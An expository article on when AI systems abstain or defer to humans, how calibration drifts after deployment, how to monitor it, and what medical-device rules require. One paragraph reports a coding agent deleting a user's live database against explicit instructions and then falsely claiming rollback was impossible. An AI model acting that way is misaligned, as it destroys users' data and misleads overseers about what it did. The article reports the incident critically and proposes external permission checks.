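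When Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that always abstained would have scored zero and come fourth. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The improvement is probably larger than these scores suggest, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

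These two figures imply that Claude Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrong, and gave a partial answer or abstained on about 9%. Wrong answers therefore made up more than half of its responses that weren't correct, a share that Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. The lowest rate is 4%, for two versions of Gemini 4. Whatever their accuracy, these versions answered at most about 4% of the questions wrong, so at k = 100 they would rank well above Claude Fable 5.2. But a model that never answers would probably match or beat all of them. The models might abstain more if the prompt stated that an error loses 100 points.

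A model should also abstain when a question has no answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on such questions in *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, some leave out necessary information, and others ask about things nobody knows. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. A carefully written prompt helped. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

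Recognising an unanswerable question is a different skill from recognising one's own errors, so a builder should test both. When Kamath and colleagues used their error predictor to identify unanswerable questions, it scored 54%, compared with 49% for always giving the more common answer.

### What the person who takes over can do

An abstention rate does not show whether a system is safe. *READY or Not* (2026), which is about AI agents in companies, notes that the rate leaves out what happens to the deferred cases. In the thyroid study, the system wrongly cleared 14 malignant images in the original dataset and sent 708 to a radiologist. Sadib and colleagues had no data on what radiologists would have decided, but if radiologists missed 5% of those 708, they would miss about 35 malignant images, more than twice as many as the system.

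The fallback's error rate on ordinary cases is a poor estimate of its error rate on deferred cases, which are usually harder. The error rate can also change with the workload. If a hospital had hired enough radiologists to review 31% of its scans, and the share rose to 63% after a distribution shift, each radiologist would have about half as much time per scan. The fallback would then have the most work when the system was least reliable.

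The builder also has to decide whether to show the person the system's tentative answer. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 45%.

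Training people to use AI may not prevent this. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 doctors who had received such training. Those who saw a language model's unaltered advice scored 85% on diagnosis, compared with 73% for those who saw advice with deliberate errors in half the cases, although they were free to ignore it.

These experiments didn't test deferred cases specifically. But a system's tentative answers are wrong more often on the cases it defers, so they are more likely to mislead the doctor there. One option is to show the answer only after the doctor has recorded an independent judgement, so that it can still serve as a second opinion.

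### When waiting is dangerous

Handing control to a person takes time, which a fast-moving system may not have. In March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on the crash in 2019.

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time the class changed. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. About 1.2 seconds before the impact, it detected that a collision was imminent. But Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The pause was meant to give the software time to check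 the hazard, or the human operator time to take over.

The pause worked like an abstention, because the system relied on the operator as a fallback instead of acting itself, but it sounded no alarm until 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator had been looking at a phone. The NTSB gave this as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety management. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from the moment the software detected the danger would have cut the impact speed to below 20 miles per hour.

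Under the usual rule of minimizing expected harm, a car should brake once the chance of a collision is above 0.1% if hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing. It would then brake long before it has identified the object. This would cause many needless stops, and hard braking can cause crashes, so the ratio has to include that harm. Slowing down gently at the first sign of uncertainty does less harm and leaves more time to decide.

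### Confirmation before an irreversible step

Software agents can usually pause safely, so they can wait for permission before doing something irreversible. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who had told it to change nothing without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then reported that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and recovered the data.

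The instruction in the prompt therefore did not stop the agent, and the agent's report of what could be undone was wrong. It is safer to put the check outside the model, for example by denying the agent's user account permission to delete live data until a person approves that particular command.

An agent should ask a person for approval based on the kind of action it is about to take rather than on its confidence, since the agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested could hardly tell their successes from their failures. The request also has to show what will be lost, for example by naming the database and giving the number of records, because a person can't judge a vague summary. A person asked to approve each of 50 steps may start approving without reading, so asking only before the one or two irreversible steps makes careful reading more likely.

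Engineers can sometimes make irreversible actions reversible. If deleted data stays recoverable for 30 days, a wrong deletion causes some inconvenience instead of the loss of the whole database, provided the agent can't also empty the backup.

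## Noticing lost calibration after deployment

An abstention threshold suits the data it was set on, so somebody has to notice when the data in use no longer match. Comparing the system's confidence with outcomes works well when the outcomes are known quickly, as with weather forecasts, but a missed cancer may not be found for a year. Fatal errors should also be rare, and an auditor needs about 3,000 labelled cases to notice a rise in their rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. At 100 scans a day, those cases take a month to collect, and the system makes about three fatal errors in that time.

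Hospitals also collect outcomes unevenly. They run further tests on patients the system flags but send home those it clears, so most of the missing outcomes are the ones needed to find cases the system missed. If a warning leads a doctor to treat a patient in time, the predicted event never happens, and the correct warning looks like a false alarm.

### Hospital models that drifted

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis and colleagues (2017) built seven models from admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on the next nine years of patients. Discrimination stayed stable, with an AUROC of about 0.75, but all seven models came to overestimate the risk of kidney injury. The overestimate grew in the regression models and stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. The share of patients with a kidney injury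 fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the same period, and Davis and colleagues linked the growing overestimate to such changes.

The drift can be much larger. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001 the average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, but only 2.8% of patients died. Overestimating risk can also be dangerous, because a surgeon who believes the estimate might refuse an operation that would have saved the patient.

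*Validation is not enough* (2026) followed several clinical AI systems after deployment and found that calibration worsened earlier and more than discrimination did. A hospital that tracks only the AUROC would therefore notice the problem late. Rising rates of missing data and delays in data entry were more closely associated with the loss of calibration than changes in the patients were, and often preceded it. The association may not be causal, but missing data are easy to count, even without diagnoses.

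A deployed model can perform poorly for reasons other than drift. The Epic Sepsis Model, used at hundreds of US hospitals, warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63, far below the developer's figures. A member of the research team said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). At least part of the gap therefore came from different definitions of sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other hospitals measured AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

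Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It trains on each hospital's data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. That is a big improvement, but most alerts were still false and results varied a lot between institutions, so the study advises each hospital to run its own validation.

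### Testing inputs and scores

Inputs and scores can be checked immediately, without waiting for diagnoses. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of testing whether new images come from the same distribution as old ones. The best method overall compares the classifier's probabilities on old and new images, one class at a time, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test measures the largest difference between the two sets in the share of images whose probability falls below the same value. With K classes, the method raises an alarm if any p-value is below 0.05/K, which keeps the false-alarm rate for the whole comparison at or below 5%.

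These are the shares of tests on small photographs and handwritten digits that detected a change:

| Change | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Moderate rotation, movement and zoom | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| One class made rarer | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Slight noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |

When a change affected only one image in ten, a sample of 1,000 images was enough to detect it about half the time. A new disease affecting 1 patient in 1,000 would be much harder to detect.

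The tests also flagged harmless changes. One flagged photographs of objects taken from new angles, although the classifier was just as accurate on them. Another flagged the official test set of handwritten digits, partly because its sixes lean differently from those in the training set. To find out whether a change does harm, Rabanser and colleagues train a second classifier to tell new images from old ones, then have a person label the images it rates most likely to be new. If the original classifier is often wrong on those, the change is dangerous. In their experiments, only 0.1% to 1% of the images needed labels.

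Simple counts can serve as a monitor too, as long as they cover the mix of events as well as the total. Ahmed (2026), in *RankShift*, scores each window of a computer log by

Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / qᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of events of type i in the window and qᵢ is its usual share. If one address goes from 2% to 30% of failed logins, it adds 3.92 to the score even if the number of failed logins stays the same. On logs from a supercomputer called Thunderbird, the AUROC was 0.983. But with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the monitor caught only 21% of the windows with anomalies.

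### A test that anyone can check every day

A hospital that runs an ordinary test at the 5% level every day should expect about 18 false alarms a year, even if its model remains perfectly stable. Farran (2026) calls this a trap in *When Your Model Stops Working*.

Conformal test martingales use betting to limit the risk of false alarms from repeated checks. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses rank p-values like those for anomaly detectors, but compares each new case with all the cases so far. If the cases are exchangeable, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no strategy for betting on them profits on average. The monitor starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the p-values are uneven. By Ville's inequality, the chance that its capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c while the cases remain exchangeable. If the alarm is set at 100, the chance of ever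 raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however often people check.

Suppose the monitor multiplies its capital by 1.5 when a p-value is below 0.5 and by 0.5 otherwise. With no shift, the average factor is 1. After a strong shift, 80% of p-values fall below 0.5, and the logarithm of the capital grows on average by

0.8 × ln 1.5 + 0.2 × ln 0.5 ≈ 0.186 per case

Reaching 100 then takes about ln(100)/0.186, or 25 cases. After a weak shift, in which 60% of p-values fall below 0.5, this bet loses money. A more cautious bet, with factors of 1.2 and 0.8, still gains, but slowly:

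| Capital that triggers the alarm | Chance of ever raising a false alarm | Delay after a strong shift (bold bet) | Delay after a weak shift (cautious bet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | at most 5% | 16 cases | 149 cases |
| 100 | at most 1% | 25 cases | 229 cases |
| 10,000 | at most 0.01% | 50 cases | 457 cases |

Making false alarms 100 times rarer only doubles the detection delay, while a weaker shift makes that delay nine times as long. Practical versions spread the capital over several bets because nobody knows the size of the shift in advance.

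The monitor also loses capital while the data are stable. After 100 stable cases, the bold bet typically has less than a millionth of its capital left, so it needs about 102 cases instead of 25 to detect the strong shift. Vovk and colleagues therefore also test procedures that in effect restart the bet at every case. These procedures don't have the lifetime guarantee. Instead, an alarm threshold of c guarantees an average of at least c cases before a false alarm. A clinic that sees 100 patients a day and accepts one false alarm a year would set c at 36,500 and detect the strong shift after about 57 cases.

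The alarm takes less than a day if the score uses only the scan. If the score needs a confirmed diagnosis and only one patient a day gets one, the alarm takes 57 days. The system handles 5,700 patients in that time, and at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, about six of them suffer an error.

Vovk and colleagues measured similar differences with a model trained to predict the quality of white wines and then given red ones. With an alarm at 100, the median delay was 29 wines when the score was the distance from the training data, and from 55 to 720 when the score compared predictions with the true quality. Distance gives a faster alarm, but it would also give one if the predictions were still good. In the slowest case, at least a quarter of runs never raised an alarm. As red wines accumulate among the earlier cases, they start to look normal and the p-values become evenly spread again.

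Farran's monitor applies the same idea to calibration by testing whether outcomes keep falling in the same parts of the predicted distributions. On simulated data, 3.8% of runs raised a false alarm, within the guaranteed limit of 5%. The average delay was 77 cases for an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for one that began in a small part of the inputs. ADWIN, an older detector without a lifetime guarantee, needed 27, 27 and 115 cases, and had fewer false alarms in this test. The guarantee can therefore delay detection, especially when a shift starts in one group of patients.

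### Alarms on real data

Real cases are often not exchangeable even when nothing important has changed. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, used a conformal martingale to decide when to adjust a system that corrects forecasts of things like weather, traffic and electricity use. The false-alarm bound allowed false alarms in about 7 of 135 runs, but the martingale raised alarms in all 135. On artificial scores that were exchangeable, it raised alarms in at most 1 run in 60.

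When Han and Qu fed the whole system artificial data without drift, all 60 runs still raised alarms. The system's own adjustments may therefore have made its scores depend on one another, although some of the real data may also have changed. Patients in an outbreak, or scans from one badly adjusted machine, could be dependent in a similar way.

Responding to the alarms then did damage. In the weather data, repeated alarms kept one system in its drift response during a brief disturbance, and its error reached about 12 times that of the same system without the monitor. With two other forecasting models, the corrections went out of control in all six runs. A builder should first run the monitor on old data for as long as it will run in use, and choose a response that does little harm if the alarm is false. Sending more cases to a person may be such a response if that person has time, but automatic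 retraining probably isn't.

Comparing every new case with the same fixed set of old cases also weakens the guarantee, because if the scores in that set happen to be low, every new case looks unusual. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reuses a fixed set, so it reports measured false-alarm rates rather than a proven bound. *WATCH* (2025) builds martingales from weighted p-values. If the weights are right, this could prevent alarms about a harmless change in the mix of patients.

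The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that a model is still calibrated. In *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026), a monitor checked 500 consecutive outputs in each run. It raised an alarm in none of the 20 runs with mild drift, in 3 with moderate drift and in 9 with strong drift.

After a real alarm, someone has to decide what to repair. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, separates two kinds of change in models that predict which mortgages people will repay early. If p is the predicted probability, the true log-odds are

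α + β × ln(p / (1 − p))

A change in α raises or lowers the risk of every loan, as when interest rates fall. A change in β means the scores separate loans more or less strongly than before. Xu tests β by taking the number of repaid loans as given and looking only at which loans people repaid, which removes α from the calculation.

On US loans from 2016 onwards, the monitor for α raised an alarm in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one that was not retrained. In April 2018, a monitor for β signalled that the model that was not retrained was weakening. An alarm for α calls for a simple recalibration, and one for β calls for a review of the model. Xu found that random variation and changes in the loans could reproduce 70% to 78% of the monthly variance in the retrained model's AUROC, so one month of low AUROC is weak evidence that a model has changed. The method for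 β needs at least five events a month, and fatal errors are probably much rarer than that.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Can anyone tell from unlabelled cases how accurate a classifier still is? Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a simple method:

1. Measure the classifier's error rate on old cases with known answers.
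2. Find the confidence threshold that has the same share of old cases below it.
3. Count the share of new cases below that threshold. This is the estimated error rate.

If the classifier is wrong on 10% of old scans, the threshold is the confidence that 10% of old scans fall below, such as 72%. If 25% of scans at a new hospital fall below 72%, the estimated accuracy there is 75%.

On newly collected and redrawn versions of ImageNet, the threshold method's estimates of accuracy were off by 2.2 percentage points on average. Estimates based on average confidence were off by 6.0 points, even after temperature scaling. When the new images showed subgroups absent from training, such as unfamiliar breeds of a known animal, the threshold method's error rose to between 10 and 20 points. Even a 1-point error in the estimate is 100 times as large as an error rate of 1 in 10,000, so the method can reveal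 a collapse in accuracy but can't show that a system is safe.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every kind of shift. Suppose a classifier calls patients ill if their scan has a shadow. At the old hospital, 10% of patients are ill, and a shadow appears in 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. At a new hospital, half of all scans have a shadow. There are at least two possible explanations:

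| | Old hospital | New hospital, if a shadow means the same risk as before | New hospital, if ill and healthy patients look the same as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with a shadow | 18% | 50% | 50% |
| Patients who are ill | 10% | 26% | 50% |
| Wrong answers | 10% | 26% | 10% |
| Ill patients missed, per 1,000 patients | 10 | 6 | 50 |

The first explanation is covariate shift and the second is label shift. The scans and the classifier's scores are identical in both, so any method that uses only these must give the same estimate for both and be wrong in at least one. Under the explanation where the classifier gives fewer wrong answers overall, it misses eight times as many patients. The label-shift correction described earlier would be right only under the second explanation. Telling the two apart requires outside knowledge or some confirmed diagnoses.

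### Language models that change or correct themselves

A company that uses a language model over the internet may not control when it changes. The provider can update the model without changing its name, and changes to the instructions, safety filters or search tool can also alter its answers. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% in March to 51% in June.

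Builders can use a dated version of the model where the provider offers one, and test it every day on a private set of questions with known answers. With 400 questions and an accuracy of about 90%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to notice a large change in accuracy or calibration. These questions don't reveal changes in what users ask, so builders need to monitor that separately.

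Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, let a model correct its own confidence during use, without labels. Their method, SECL, watches for changes in the entropy of the model's output. When it detects one, it processes the next 50 questions in three steps:

1. The model answers and states its confidence.
2. An unchanged copy judges whether the answer is true, and compares it with alternative answers.
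3. If the two confidences differ enough, a small training step moves the stated one towards the copy's.

They tested four small models on 2,000 questions that moved from mathematics to general knowledge, science and common misconceptions:

| Model | ECE before | ECE with SECL | AUROC before | AUROC with SECL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.510 | 0.587 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.684 | 0.643 |
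| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.558 | 0.548 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.521 |

Calibration improved greatly, but for three of the four models, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than before. When the subjects were in reverse order, the larger Llama model's ECE fell by 16% instead of 63%.

Letting the system grade itself is risky. When Hedna and colleagues replaced the true-or-false judgement with agreement among ten samples, the ECE of the smaller Llama model rose to 0.432, about 2.5 times its original value, because the model had learned the new signal's overconfidence. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the true-or-false judgement was itself worse calibrated than the stated confidence. A builder needs labelled answers to discover this, and a judgement that works on one subject may fail on another.

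Self-correction also makes audits harder, because a model's confidence in its answer to the same question can change depending on what other people asked before. Hedna and colleagues recommend logging each decision to adapt and saving copies of the adjusted weights.

### Getting labels before anyone is harmed

Silent running is the safest source of labels. The system processes real cases but nobody sees its answers, so every patient still gets the usual tests, including those the system would have sent home. At 100 scans a day, collecting 30,000 cases takes 300 days, and a major update could mean starting again. Existing practice misses some illnesses, so some of the labels will be wrong. Silent running also can't show how doctors will react to the system's advice.

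**Staged release** lets the system act on a small share of cases first, so that outcomes can be seen before it handles the rest. Suppose a service has 1,000 patients a day, a missed illness takes 60 days to appear, and the error rate is 1 in 1,000. A full release would cause about 60 errors before the first one came to light. A release to 1% of patients would probably cause one or none. But collecting enough cases to show that errors are rare would then take years, so staging is better for catching large failures than small ones.

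**Random audits** send some of the system's decisions to an expert, who checks them without seeing the system's answer. Sampling more of the dangerous cases finds more errors for the same work. Suppose a system clears 10,000 scans a month and misses 20 illnesses, 16 of them among the 500 scans that came from a new scanner. If experts review 500 scans chosen at random, they find one missed illness on average. If they review 300 from the new scanner and 200 of the others, they find about ten.

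The auditors estimate the total number of errors by dividing the errors found in each group by the share of that group they reviewed, then adding the results. They still need to review some apparently safe cases, or they would never find an error that the system makes with high confidence on a familiar scanner. An audit prevents harm only if the expert answers while doctors can still treat the patient.

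**Near-miss reports** record errors that somebody caught in time. If a second reader catches nine errors in ten, there are nine near misses for every error that reaches a patient, so a rise in errors shows up much sooner. But the reports include only errors that people recognise and choose to report. A fall in reports could mean the system has improved, or that the second reader has begun to trust it too much.

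### What regulators require

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to actively and systematically gather and analyse data on a device's performance and safety throughout its life. They must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if somebody died. Incidents that might have led to a death also count as serious, so manufacturers must report some near misses. They must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a similar duty to monitor high-risk AI, but that duty does not yet apply to medical devices.

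In the United States, manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They have the same deadline for reporting a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals have 10 working days to report a death. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices recommends a plan for monitoring performance after release, but it is not binding. The FDA can also authorise planned updates, such as retraining, in advance if the manufacturer specifies how it will test them.

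None of these rules specifies how to measure calibration or how quickly drift must be detected. The reporting deadlines start only when the manufacturer or hospital learns of an incident, so they may never start if another hospital finds a missed cancer a year later.
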